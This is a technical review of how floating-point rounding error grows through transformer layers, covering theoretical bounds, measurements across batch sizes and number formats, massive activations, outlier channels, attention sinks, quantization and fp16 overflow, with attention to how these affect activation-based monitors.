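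The experiments used small transformers with random weights. In one set, each transformer had 40 blocks, 20 coordinates per token and 20 tokens. The researchers simulated low precision by rounding intermediate values. Over 5,000 random draws, the average error grew almost exponentially with depth. The median error was orders of magnitude lower, so a few draws with very large errors dominated the average.

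Another experiment scaled up the product of the key and query matrices. The bound allows the error to grow with the tenth power of that scale in a 10-block model and the twentieth power in a 20-block model. The measured error grew roughly in proportion to the scale with 10 blocks and to its square with 20. Larger key and query matrices did increase the error, but far less than the bound allows. The networks were untrained, so these growth rates can't be applied to a trained language model.

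### The small-gain condition

Baek's theory stays closer to the recursion and keeps the sources of error apart. Each block's fresh error has an attention part, a LayerNorm part and a remainder for everything else. To first order, the theory bounds the final relative error by

u × Σ_l (M_l / ‖X_L‖) × Π_(k>l) (1 + ρ_k)

M_l is the size of the new error that block l can create per unit of u, and ‖X_L‖ is the length of the final activations. The gain ρ_k is the largest factor by which block k's update can stretch any small error. The product on the right is the largest factor by which the blocks after l could together stretch an error from block l.

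The small-gain condition is that ρ_k is less than 1, so a block's reaction to an error is always smaller than the error. Baek shows that I + J_k then has an inverse, and that the block can't stretch one direction more than (1 + ρ_k) / (1 − ρ_k) times as much as another. Baek concludes that residual connections limit how errors compound.

The condition prevents drastic changes within one block, but over many blocks it still allows errors to die out or overwhelm the signal. With a gain of 0.2, each block multiplies an error by between 0.8 and 1.2, so the combined factor over 32 blocks can be anywhere from 0.0008 to about 340. Baek's bound on the final error doesn't need the condition, and it can't represent damping because 1 + ρ_k is never less than 1.

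Baek first checked the separate parts of the theory on toy calculations, such as an attention step with two tokens, where predictions and measurements agreed almost perfectly. The harder test used GPT-2 in bf16 and fp16 on Wikipedia text, with 18 runs of 96 passages each. Computing the exact coefficients would take too much computation, so Baek estimated them from the model's activations. The predicted error correlated with the actual error in every run, with an average correlation of 0.37. Leaving out the effect of later blocks lowered the average to 0.21.

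Baek also tested whether the theory identifies the most harmful layers by replacing one low-precision block at a time with its fp32 version and measuring how much the final error fell. The theory ranked the more harmful of two layers first 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Including later blocks helped in 17 of the 18 runs, so the recursion evidently captures something real about GPT-2, but it is still a weak practical predictor of which inputs or layers will have large errors.

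### Why typical errors are far below the bounds

A worst-case bound has to add the lengths of errors because its assumptions allow them all to point the same way. Over 32 blocks, this makes the bound 5.7 times as large as the typical total for independent errors. The same thing happens inside every long sum. The total error from 4,096 roundings is 4,096 times the size of one if they all go in the most harmful direction, but typically about 64 times if they are independent.

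Assuming the largest possible amplification at every block can greatly overestimate how much an error grows. Suppose a block doubles errors along one direction and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged. Its worst-case factor is 2, but a random error has only about 1/64 of its length along that direction, so the block lengthens it by less than 0.04% on average. If 32 such blocks double errors along unrelated directions, a random error grows by about 1%, but multiplying the worst-case factors gives a bound of 2³², or more than four billion.

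If all 32 blocks double the same direction, the bound is much closer to the actual growth. The small part of the error along that direction doubles at each block and ends up tens of millions of times as long as the entire initial error. Alignment between blocks can therefore matter much more than alignment among fresh errors. We can't tell which case applies from the norms of the separate Jacobians, because they leave out the directions.

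The bound rises further when error is measured relative to each coordinate separately. Suppose a coordinate of the stream is 1.00 with an error of 0.004, and the next block adds −0.99. The coordinate is now 0.01, and the error, still 0.004, is 40% of it. A bound on the worst coordinate must cover this case, even though the error in the vector as a whole has hardly changed and would shift a linear probe's score by the same small amount as before.

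### Residual scaling

Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, models the average case instead. The theory adds independent random noise to every weight matrix and to every activation that enters a matrix multiplication, in proportion to the size of the numbers there. The amplification of the whole network, G, is how far its output moves per unit of noise. Because the noise is independent from place to place, the squared contributions add.

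The central assumption is that a relative error of a given size has the same effect on the output wherever it enters. Now let each block add s × F_l(h_l) to the stream, where s is a fixed number called the branch scale. An error inside the block reaches the stream multiplied by s, and its square by s². For a network with D blocks this gives

G² = G₀² + κ s² D

where G₀ covers the input and output layers and κ is a constant that depends on the architecture. With a fixed s, the error in a deep network grows with the square root of depth, like the independent case in the 32-block example. If the designer sets s to 1/√D, the depth cancels and the error stops growing.

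Normalizing before each block has a similar effect without any deliberate scaling. Each block adds an update of about the same size, while the length of the stream grows like √l. The update of block l is therefore about 1/√l of the stream, and its contribution to the squared error is proportional to 1/l. Over 32 blocks these contributions sum to about 4, instead of 32 if every block contributed equally. The total error is the square root of this sum, so doubling the depth to 64 raises it by about 8%.

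The benefit applies to errors made inside the blocks. Tarawneh adds no noise to the residual stream itself, so the theory omits the rounding when a server adds an update to the stream and stores the sum in bf16. That rounding error is proportional to the size of the whole stream, and neither a small branch scale nor normalization reduces it.

Tarawneh's main measure is the precision floor, the noise level at which accuracy falls halfway to chance. In small networks that classify pictures of clothing, with s fixed, the floor fell from 0.38 at 8 layers to 0.20 at 64, so deeper networks tolerated less noise. With s = 1/√D, it rose slightly over the same range, to 0.41. The two designs are identical at 8 layers, so the difference comes from the scaling and not from the residual connection itself.

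Across 13 trained designs, including image networks and small vision transformers, the floor was close to 1.45/G, so quickly measuring G at full precision can predict how much noise a network tolerates. The assumption that errors travel equally well from every depth was less accurate. In the standard trained image networks and transformers, G was flat or fell slightly with depth, so training had made them damp errors a little. GPT-2 models also had a lower G at 48 blocks than at 12, but the deeper models are also wider, so depth may not be the cause.

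In ordinary fully connected networks without residual connections, each layer multiplied the inherited error by 1.01 to 1.05. Tarawneh also tested whether fresh errors cancel inherited ones, as Chen and colleagues (2026) had proposed to explain why language models tolerate quantization so well. With 6-bit quantization, the fully connected networks showed essentially no cancellation on average. In the image networks, fresh and inherited errors reinforced each other slightly, if anything. These results support treating fresh and inherited errors as independent, although Tarawneh didn't run this test on language models.

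Tarawneh recommends checking that the network responds linearly before applying any first-order theory. If it does, G is the same at 0.2% noise as at 1%. Seven of nine pretrained language models passed this check. In the two that failed, the smallest models in the Pythia family, G was 1.6 and 1.9 times as large at 0.2% noise as at 1%. The bf16 rounding unit, 0.4%, lies between these noise levels, so the recursion may be unreliable for these two models at the size of error that ordinary bf16 inference produces.

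## What measurements show about error growth with depth

The theories don't determine the amplification factor, and measurements of it at first seem inconsistent. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) describes an "avalanche" in the early layers, in which a tiny perturbation either dies out or grows rapidly. Zhu and colleagues report that squared error rises exponentially through the network. Khatri finds almost no growth, with relative error rising by a median of 1% per block from block 3 onward.

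Most of the conflict between these results disappears when they are put on a common scale. Islam and colleagues divide the change in the output by the size of an extremely small perturbation. Zhu and colleagues report absolute error. Khatri reports relative error starting at block 3, after any early jump has happened.

### Khatri's comparison of serving configurations

Khatri's experiment comes closest to the conditions of a deployed monitor because it varies only the serving configuration. Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B on text messages, sentences from film reviews, and the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Each model processed the same texts, padded to 128 tokens, at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and in fp32, bf16 and fp16.

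Khatri saved the residual stream after block 3 and at 50%, 75% and 100% of the model's depth, for the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. Two runs may generate different text, so the figures below come from the last prompt token, where both runs have read the same text.

All comparisons between batch sizes stay on one type of GPU. The two 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger GPU for fp32, so comparing their fp32 and 16-bit runs changes the chip as well as the format. Changing only the batch size gave these median relative errors:

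| Model | bf16 | fp16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3% | 0.17% | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 0.13% | 0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.49% | overflow | 0.00005% |

In both 16-bit formats, the typical coordinate moved by three or four representable steps, as expected from rounding noise. The errors hardly depended on the length of the text or of the activation vector.

To measure growth, Khatri divided the relative error at each recorded depth by the error at the previous one and converted the ratio to a growth factor per block. The median factor was 1.01. Between block 3 and the last block, the error rose by a median factor of 1.5. Across models and settings, deeper blocks had between 1.1 and 6.4 times the error of block 3. Even a 6.4-fold increase, if it built up over Llama's last 29 blocks, would mean growth of less than 7% per block.

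Activations computed in batches of 4 and 16 differed about as much as those computed in batches of 4 and 8. If a larger batch pushed the activations steadily in one direction, the distance from 4 to 16 would equal the distance from 4 to 8 plus the distance from 8 to 16. At the prompt, that additive prediction was off by a median of 50%, while the prediction of equal distances was off by a median of 1.5%.

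This rules out a drift that builds up with batch size. Each batch size could still have its own offset, shared by all inputs, because three offsets equally far from one another would pass the same test.

The noise leaves the overall arrangement of the activations almost intact. Every prompt comparison scored at least 0.995 on linear CKA, a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same shape. Fine detail changes more, and in bf16 the overlap between an example's ten nearest neighbors in the two runs was about 95%. A monitor that compares each new activation with its nearest stored examples is therefore more exposed to the noise than one that draws a single boundary.

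The noise tends to vary more in directions where the data varies more. Khatri ranked the 50 main directions of variation in the data by how much the data varied along them, then by how much the noise did. The two rankings had a median correlation of 0.88. Rounding should produce this pattern, since larger values get larger errors. We therefore can't assume that the directions a probe uses are free of noise.

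### Absolute and relative growth

Zhu and colleagues ran five models in bf16 and fed each one the tokens that an fp32 run had generated. After every block, they recorded the mean squared difference between the two residual streams. The data came from 32 medical exam questions, with up to 1,024 generated tokens each. They didn't normalize the difference by the stream's magnitude, so it rises when the magnitude rises, even if the relative error stays the same.

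A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the relative error rises by a factor of 1.5 between block 3 and block 32, as in Khatri's data. The growth in squared error then depends mostly on how fast the stream lengthens:

| Growth of the stream per block | Growth of the stream over 29 blocks | Growth of the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2 |
| 5% | 4 | 38 |
| 10% | 16 | 570 |
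| 15% | 58 | 7,500 |

In their main text, Zhu and colleagues explain their curve by saying that noise "magnifies multiplicatively" as it moves deeper, but their appendix fits the calculation above better. They observe there that inherited errors are typically orders of magnitude smaller than the activations, so the error in each block's update depends mainly on the activations. They therefore approximate the total squared error by adding up the errors of the separate blocks. If that approximation is good, the curve must be exponential mainly because late blocks make larger errors of their own, as they would if they were rounding larger numbers, rather than because they amplify early errors.

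A simple version of the error recursion reproduces both results. In this version, the stream lengthens by 10% per block. Each block adds an independent rounding error that is a fixed fraction of the stream's current length, and passes on older errors without changing their length. Older errors therefore shrink by about 9% per block relative to the stream, but new errors offset this shrinkage. From block 3 to block 32, the relative error grows by a factor of 1.5 and the squared absolute error by a factor of nearly 600.

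The 10% is an assumption chosen to make the numbers match, since Khatri doesn't report how fast the streams lengthen. But the example shows that Khatri's 1.01 combines a block's effect on old errors with the new error the block adds, so it isn't the recursion's amplification factor. Inherited errors can shrink relative to the stream even while the total slowly grows.

In this model the early blocks contribute very little to the final error, as Zhu and colleagues found in real models. They also tested how many layers could run without extra precision for queries, keys and values before the median final squared error rose by more than 20%. They could omit the extra precision from the first 11 of Qwen3-8B's 36 blocks, and from the first 5 to 15 blocks in the other four models. The test covers only one of several sources of error, so it supports the finding but doesn't prove it.

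This explanation works only if the updates get larger with depth. If every block added an update of the same size, the stream would lengthen by a smaller percentage at each block, and the squared error wouldn't keep rising exponentially.

### Residual-norm growth and layerwise Lyapunov exponents

There is some evidence of such growth in very small models. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured Lyapunov exponents in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, which have 6 and 12 blocks. A Lyapunov exponent is the natural logarithm of the factor by which a small difference grows per step, so zero means no growth, and Khatri's factor of 1.01 corresponds to an exponent of about 0.01.

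For each block, Farid searched for the direction that the block stretches most and took the logarithm of that stretch. Subtracting the logarithm of the growth in the stream's length gave an exponent for relative error. After training, this exponent averaged 2.32 in the smaller model and 2.17 in the larger one, which correspond to stretching by factors of 10 and 9 in a single block. Before training, the factors were about 2.

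An error doesn't receive the full stretch at every block, because the direction that one block stretches most is mostly not the direction that the next block stretches most. If it did, it would grow by a factor of about 200 billion over the larger model's 12 blocks. Farid also measured the largest stretch through all the blocks together, this time without correcting for the length of the stream, and found that it was roughly a thousandfold in both models. Training made the single blocks much more sensitive, but it also made their most sensitive directions less aligned, so the stretch through the whole network rose far less than the single-block figures would suggest.

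Farid doesn't list the growth of the stream itself, but it can be estimated from the other figures. In the larger model, the exponent for the whole network is 0.58 per block, which is 22% of the uncorrected average for single blocks, so that average must be about 2.6. The corrected average is 2.17. The difference of about 0.5 comes from the stream's own growth, which means the stream lengthens by about 60% per block. By the same calculation, the smaller model's stream at least doubles at each block.

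Both streams become at least about a hundred times longer over the whole network, which accounts for most of the thousandfold stretch. Relative to the stream, even an error in the most sensitive direction grows only by a factor of roughly 2 to 10 from the first block to the last. A random rounding error should grow less, because little of its length lies along that direction.

These are rough inferences from rounded averages over eight prompts of 16 tokens. Farid also measured the length of the stream for all 16 tokens together, so a few enormous values at one token could account for much of the growth. Still, the figures make it plausible that squared error can rise by several orders of magnitude while relative error barely changes. Settling the question for the larger models would require dividing Zhu and colleagues' squared errors by the squared length of the stream at each block.

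### Three regimes for a tiny perturbation

Islam and colleagues start from a different place. They take the embedding of a prompt, which is the vector that enters the first block, and add a small vector of length ε in a chosen direction v. They then measure how far this moves the last vector the model computes before it scores the possible next tokens. Writing f for everything in between, their measure of sensitivity is

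D(ε, v) = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε

Most of these tests ran in fp32 on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The behavior falls into three regimes, depending on ε.

In the constant regime, the perturbation is so small that the output stays identical to the last bit. For the prompt "The capital of France is", Llama's output began to change at a perturbation size ε of about 10⁻¹⁰. This threshold was about the same in all 4,096 directions tested, even though in exact arithmetic the model would be hundreds of times more sensitive in some directions than in others.

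The chaotic regime begins just above the threshold. There, the output moves in sudden jumps, the direction of the perturbation hardly matters, and D can reach the millions. At much larger values of ε, such as 0.1, the model enters the signal-dominated regime, where the response follows the Jacobian of the whole network. For the same prompt, that Jacobian stretches its most sensitive direction by a factor of 615.

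The constant regime comes from fp32 rounding. If an embedding coordinate is about 0.01, neighboring fp32 numbers are about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart. A perturbation of length 10⁻¹⁰, spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, changes each one by less than 2 × 10⁻¹², so nearly all of them round back to their original values, and only coordinates very close to zero can change.

Once one coordinate changes, the difference spreads as it does when the batch size changes, and the output moves by roughly the amount of rounding noise that the format produces anyway. The size of this jump does not depend on ε, but D divides it by ε. Islam and colleagues also note that dividing a rare jump by a tiny step gives a huge slope even when the change is small.

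Researchers moved Llama's embeddings through a series of tiny steps on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The slope between consecutive steps averaged 3.8 million, but the median was zero because most steps changed nothing. Despite the large average slope, the largest total movement of the output was 0.0001.

A rounding jump of fixed size is enough to produce the chaotic and signal-dominated regimes. In the following illustration, the output responds by 615ε, as the Jacobian predicts for the most sensitive direction, and rounding adds an unrelated jump of length 0.0001:

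| ε | Response without rounding | Response with the jump | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00000006 | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.000006 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.00006 | 0.00012 | 1,200 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 620 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.06 | 0.06 | 615 |

Nothing in this illustration amplifies errors by a million. D is that large in the first row only because ε is so small.

A total movement of 0.0001 also looks unexceptional compared with Khatri's results. Islam and colleagues don't give the length of the output vector, but if its 4,096 coordinates have a typical size of 1, the length is 64 and the relative change is about 0.00016%. That is about three times the difference Khatri found in Gemma when only the batch size changed in fp32.

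Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They estimated the sensitivity along a given direction by running the model repeatedly with extra random noise and averaging the outputs. The estimate was above 900 with a single run, about 600 with ten, and settled near the Jacobian's prediction of 615 with more. So the model has a smooth response under the rounding noise, and modest averaging recovers it. Changing the number format also shifted the regimes as this account predicts, toward larger perturbations in bf16 and smaller ones in 64-bit arithmetic.

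Llama's result on TruthfulQA fits less neatly. The largest movement was 0.0146, more than a hundred times the figure for AdvBench. We can't tell from the published averages whether some prompts amplify rounding errors much more than others or something else about those runs differed.

### The jump in the first few blocks

The word "avalanche" also implies a location, though Islam and colleagues give little evidence for one. They place the effect in the early layers in their abstract, but emphasize very large gains in later layers when they describe the layer-by-layer curves for ε = 10⁻¹⁰. They give no figures for separate blocks.

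Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) provide better evidence for an early jump in *Chaos in reason*. They perturbed the embedding of one token in a 28-block model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, running in fp16, and tracked the perturbation's size from block to block. It grew rapidly in the first few blocks, stayed roughly level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last blocks. The pattern was similar in a second model, Phi-4-mini.

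In the level stretch, the size of the perturbation was nearly proportional to its initial size, with a fitted exponent of 0.993 where exact proportionality would give 1. Below a certain initial size, the perturbation stayed at a constant floor, which Jaca and colleagues attribute to fp16 rounding. A floor of this kind, which they observed directly, would explain the huge ratios in the chaotic regime.

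Normalization probably causes much of the early growth, although neither group tested this. For example, an embedding with 4,096 coordinates of typical size 0.01 has a length of 0.64. Before applying its learned constants, RMSNorm makes both this embedding and a perturbation at right angles to it about 100 times longer. The first block therefore computes with a much longer perturbation, although its size relative to the embedding is unchanged.

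The factor of 615 in Llama may also be mostly a change of scale. If the embedding has a length of 0.64 and the output a length of 64, scale accounts for a factor of 100, which leaves a relative stretch of about 6 along the most sensitive direction. That would fall within the range of 2 to 10 inferred for the Pythia models. Both lengths are assumptions, so the agreement is suggestive at best.

Rounding differences between two servers begin in another way, since both servers start from identical embeddings and there is no initial perturbation to enlarge.

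Khatri's readings show that once an error appears, it reaches its usual size by block 3. The readings at that block include about 60,000 comparisons between bf16 runs with different batch sizes. The two activation vectors were identical in 24 of them, and the relative error was between 0.1% and 3.2% in all the others.

Islam and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which either no difference survives or the error reaches the format's noise level within three blocks. Khatri's growth rate of 1% per block applies after this early jump, so the two results don't conflict.

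Because the error jumps early, moving a monitor to a very early layer adds little stability. At block 3, the median relative error is already about two-thirds of its final value.

### Chaos, rare cases and unmeasured blocks

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small differences grow exponentially until they are as large as the signal, and after that their initial size no longer matters. Jaca and colleagues find something like this in generated text, where one changed word can make two answers diverge. Within a single pass through the network, the evidence suggests that errors do not grow this way.

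Zhu and colleagues found that the final squared error was 23 to 54 times smaller in fp16 than in bf16, depending on the model. The error itself was therefore about 5 to 7 times smaller. Exact proportionality to the rounding unit would make it 8 times smaller, so the final error still roughly scales with the rounding unit. If errors had grown until they saturated, the fp16 and bf16 runs would have ended up about equally far from an fp32 run. The comparison rules out that kind of saturation, but it doesn't show how much the errors were amplified along the way.

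Rare large errors may matter more than typical ones. Khatri's growth rates are medians, which don't show how large the rare errors get. Zhu and colleagues found occasional squared errors so extreme that they had to use a fitting method that limits the influence of outliers. A misuse monitor that handles millions of requests will encounter such cases. The experiments also differ in text length. Khatri measured the end of texts padded to 128 tokens, while Zhu and colleagues followed answers of up to 1,024 tokens, which give errors more opportunity to arrive through stored keys and values. No one has yet shown that the 1% figure holds for long contexts.

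A method from another field could fill some of these gaps. *TTrace* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looks for silent bugs in software that trains a model across many GPUs by comparing its intermediate results with those of a trusted program on one GPU. This requires knowing how much of the difference is ordinary rounding. A single threshold for all layers doesn't work, because rounding errors accumulate and can exceed the rounding unit in deep layers even when the program is correct.

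Jiang and colleagues first measure how much error to expect. They run a trusted program twice, the second time after adding random changes about the size of the rounding unit to the inputs. The relative difference between the two runs at each point in the network sets the threshold for that point. To trace a bug to one component, they also replace every component's inputs with matching values in the trusted program and the one being tested. This removes the error inherited from earlier layers and leaves only what that component adds.

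They used this method to detect 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, and it worked in both bf16 and an 8-bit format. Ordinary rounding errors must be predictable enough, at least in those models, for a bug to stand out. Before training a probe, a developer could run the same two-pass comparison on their own model and its usual prompts to measure the relative error after every block, including blocks 1 and 2, where Khatri took no readings.

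## Massive activations and outlier channels

Relative error is the size of the error divided by the length of the activation vector, and in many models a few coordinates (channels) account for nearly all of that length. Unusually large values follow two patterns. A massive activation is a value hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical, and it occurs in a few channels at a few tokens, almost always including the first token of the text. An outlier channel has much larger values than the other channels at nearly every token.

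One model can have both massive activations and outlier channels. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found values above 1,000 in channels 1423 and 1806 of Qwen3-235B-A22B at the first token. Channel 1423 also had unusually large values at most other tokens. In Qwen3-Next, no value exceeded 38.5, but channel 1572 still had unusually large values across tokens.

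Massive activations and outlier channels drew attention largely because they interfere with 8-bit arithmetic. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to Tim Dettmers and colleagues, who described outlier features in 2022, and Mingjie Sun and colleagues, who defined massive activations in 2024.

### Current magnitudes

Chen and colleagues ran 24 open models on the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens in all, and recorded the largest values. Some of the figures below come from one representative layer, so the true maximum may be higher.

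| Model | Largest value | Median size in the same token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 696,320 | 31 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 245,760 | 87 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43,008 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.7 |

Larger models usually have larger peaks than smaller ones of the same family, but size is a poor guide across families. Gemma-3-4B's peak was 14 times that of Qwen3-8B, which has twice as many parameters. The two Qwen models whose names end in A3B, which use a mixture of experts, had peaks 14 and 23 times lower than those of similar Qwen models without experts, though two pairs are too few to establish a rule. In 22 of the 24 models, the largest value was in the residual stream, where probes usually get their input.

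Results conflict on whether GPT-OSS has massive activations. Qiu and colleagues report that it has none, while Chen and colleagues found a value of 43,008 in the 20-billion-parameter version. Qiu and colleagues averaged over layers, but that doesn't explain the difference, because a value that large in even one layer would raise the average over a few dozen layers above 1,000. Anyone monitoring this model would need to measure its activations directly.

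### How massive activations arise and persist

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models and found that one or two early steps create them. In Qwen3-8B, the MLP in block 7 creates them. The values then stay almost constant until the MLPs in the last two blocks, 35 and 36, cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

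An MLP of this type computes two sets of numbers from the same input, passes one set through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the two sets together. At tokens with massive activations, the nonlinear function changes its input very little, so the MLP roughly multiplies the input by itself. For an affected channel k, the output is close to

λ_k (s · h)²

where h is the normalized input, s is a particular direction and λ_k is an unusually large constant. An input twice as well aligned with s produces four times the output, and most tokens are hardly aligned with it at all.

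The first token is aligned with s because it can attend only to itself. Each early attention step therefore applies the same fixed matrix to it, whatever the rest of the prompt contains, and this turns its vector toward s. In all seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98% of vocabulary entries produced massive activations when placed first. Periods and line breaks can also become aligned with s, because some early attention heads make them attend mostly to themselves.

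A massive activation persists in the residual stream because intermediate blocks add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Any of those blocks could in principle subtract it. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026), a study of four models with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters, argues that they leave it in place because they barely respond to the affected channels, a property the paper calls read-blindness.

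Judging by their scores, the effect is weaker than its name suggests. Even in the layer that responds least, attention's value matrix typically gives these channels about 53% to 65% of the usual weight, and the MLP's input matrices 72% to 83%. But the difference from other channels is very consistent. When the researchers trained a model whose value matrix had to treat all directions equally, the largest activation fell only from 2,270 to 2,120, and the other input matrices still gave these channels less weight.

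The two groups disagree about whether the affected channels share a direction s. Sun and colleagues found that these channels have nearly the same direction in Llama 2 7B. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found the directions only slightly more similar for affected channels than for ordinary ones. But they averaged over all layers, which could hide a shared direction in the few layers that create massive activations.

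Some newer models, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, replace most of their attention layers with linear attention, which uses less compute and summarizes earlier tokens in a fixed amount of memory. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* that massive activations in these hybrids peak just before each full attention layer. Between these layers, the values drop if full attention is rare and form a plateau if it is frequent. Two neighboring layers of a hybrid can therefore have very different maximum values.

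Su and colleagues also deleted the four largest coordinates at the input to each full attention layer in six hybrid models. Average accuracy on standard tests fell by 22% to 64% relative to the intact models. A developer can safely drop large channels from a monitor's copy of the stream, but not from the stream itself.

### Attention sinks

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, even when no token is relevant. In that case, many heads put the weight on the first token. That token's value vector is small, so the head adds little to the residual stream. A token that absorbs attention in this way is called an attention sink.

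Massive activations make it easy for a head to attend to the sink. Normalization limits every coordinate's magnitude to √d, or 64 in a model with 4,096 channels, before any learned constants are applied. If a few huge channels dominate the vector, nearly all other coordinates shrink toward zero. The huge channels also keep almost the same ratios to one another from token to token, so very different tokens end up with nearly the same normalized vector and nearly the same key. A head only has to learn queries that match this key.

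But sinks and massive activations don't need each other. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed in one design choice at a time:

| Change | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each attention and MLP step | 45% | 520 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention channel | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onward | 13% | 38,470 |

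The sink ratio measures how common sinks are. Extra normalization removed most of the massive activation but left the sinks in place, while training only on long contexts removed most sinks but made the largest activation ten times larger. The gate lets the model reduce a head's output directly, which makes sinks unnecessary.

A rounding error in a sink's key can also affect many tokens, because every later token uses the same stored key. Suppose a head puts 90% of its weight on the sink, and rounding in the key raises the sink's score by 0.04. The share left for all other tokens falls from 10% to about 9.65%, so the head's useful output shrinks by 3.5%.

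### Why outlier channels help the model

Qiu and colleagues argue that outlier channels control the size of the other channels after normalization. RMSNorm divides the whole vector by its root mean square, which a large channel raises. If 4,095 channels have size 1 and one has size 100, the root mean square is about 1.86, so normalization shrinks the ordinary channels to 0.54 and the large one to 54. The model can therefore make the ordinary channels stronger or weaker by changing the large one.

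RMSNorm then multiplies each channel by its learned constant. These constants are mostly close to 1, but Qiu and colleagues found values as low as 0.004 for outlier channels. A constant of 0.006 would reduce the 54 in the example to 0.32. So the outlier channel affects the others through the division, but the multiplication then removes most of its own value.

Training experiments support this account. A 2-billion-parameter model failed to train when every value in the stream was limited to 100. With attention gates, which reduce massive activations and sinks, even a limit of 10 raised the model's final loss by only 0.003. Outlier channels therefore seem useful to the gated model but not essential.

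### A shared INT8 scale

INT8 quantization approximates each value as a whole number, usually from −127 to 127, times a scale. If one scale covers a set of activations and the largest is 1,000, the scale must be 1,000/127, or about 7.9, so the only available values are 0, ±7.9, ±15.7 and so on. Everything smaller than about 3.9 in magnitude becomes zero, including all the ordinary values near 1.

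For a peak of 17,664, as in Qwen3-8B, the step is 139. In the layer that Chen and colleagues list, the roughly 99% of values that were no larger than about 4 would all round to zero. Giving each token its own scale limits the damage from massive activations to the few tokens that have them. It doesn't help with an outlier channel, which is large at nearly every token. Some quantization methods therefore keep the large channels in higher precision, and others rotate the vector to spread the large values over many channels.

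Chen and colleagues quantized the activations of eight models using a single shared scale. In most of the models with medium or high peaks, the quantization error was 20% to 32% of the length of the activations, compared with 3.5% in Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose values stay small. They then clipped the largest 0.1% of values so that the scale could fit the rest. The error rose above 95% in most of the medium- and high-peak models, because the clipped values accounted for nearly all of the length. Clipping gives ordinary values much finer steps, but the error measured against total length is lower without clipping, even though the ordinary values are then erased.

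### Sums in floating point

bf16 and fp16 don't have this problem, because they round each value relative to its own size. A value near 1 keeps an error of at most 0.4% in bf16 even if the next channel holds 17,664. The trouble starts when the computation adds something to the large value.

Neighboring bf16 numbers are 128 apart at 17,664. If a server stores the residual stream in bf16, any update smaller than 64 to a channel holding that value disappears. Suppose a late MLP then cancels the massive activation by adding −17,654, which should leave 10. The kernel rounds −17,654 to −17,664, and the channel ends up at 0. If earlier rounding had pushed the stored value up to the next bf16 number, 17,792, the channel would end up at 128. In both cases, an error that was small relative to the massive activation is large relative to the value that should remain. These errors occur at the few tokens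 with massive activations, so a monitor that uses those tokens in the last blocks is the most exposed.

### Overflow in fp16

Gemma-3-4B's peak activation of 245,760 is nearly four times 65,504, the largest number fp16 can represent. The peaks of Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-27B also exceed this limit. GPT-OSS-20B's peak of 43,008 is below the limit but already about two-thirds of it.

When a value exceeds the limit, the hardware replaces it with infinity. The next RMSNorm computes an infinite root mean square, and dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN ("not a number"). Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so the next matrix multiplication turns every coordinate of that token's vector into NaN. Attention then passes the NaNs to later tokens.

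This explains the NaNs that Khatri found in Gemma-3-4B from the middle of the network onward. They appeared at every batch size and on every dataset, although the activations at the end of the prompt were still finite after block 3. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, reported the same kind of overflow in Gemma 3 on older Nvidia chips such as the T4 and V100, whose fast matrix units support fp16 but not bf16.

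Khatri calls this a validity failure rather than noise, and recommends that operators detect it and refuse to use the result. Detection needs an explicit check because a greater-than comparison with NaN is always false, so a monitor that raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold would let every request through without reporting an error. Replacing overflowed values with 65,504 would remove the NaNs, but the model would then compute with about a quarter of the correct peak value.

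### Effects on length, cosine similarity and relative error

Large channels can make unrelated activations look alike. Suppose two tokens are unrelated in 4,095 channels of typical size 1, but both have the value 100 in the remaining one. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, is about 0.71. With a shared value of 1,000, the similarity rises to 0.996. Sun and colleagues saw this effect in Llama 2 7B. Tokens with massive activations had quite different vectors before the MLP that creates those activations, but their cosine similarities were close to 1 after it.

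The same channels can make a harmless change look large. If a coordinate at 17,664 moves by one bf16 step and nothing else changes, the relative error is about 0.7%. That is more than the typical difference between two bf16 runs of Gemma-3-4B, but a probe that ignores this coordinate would give the same score.

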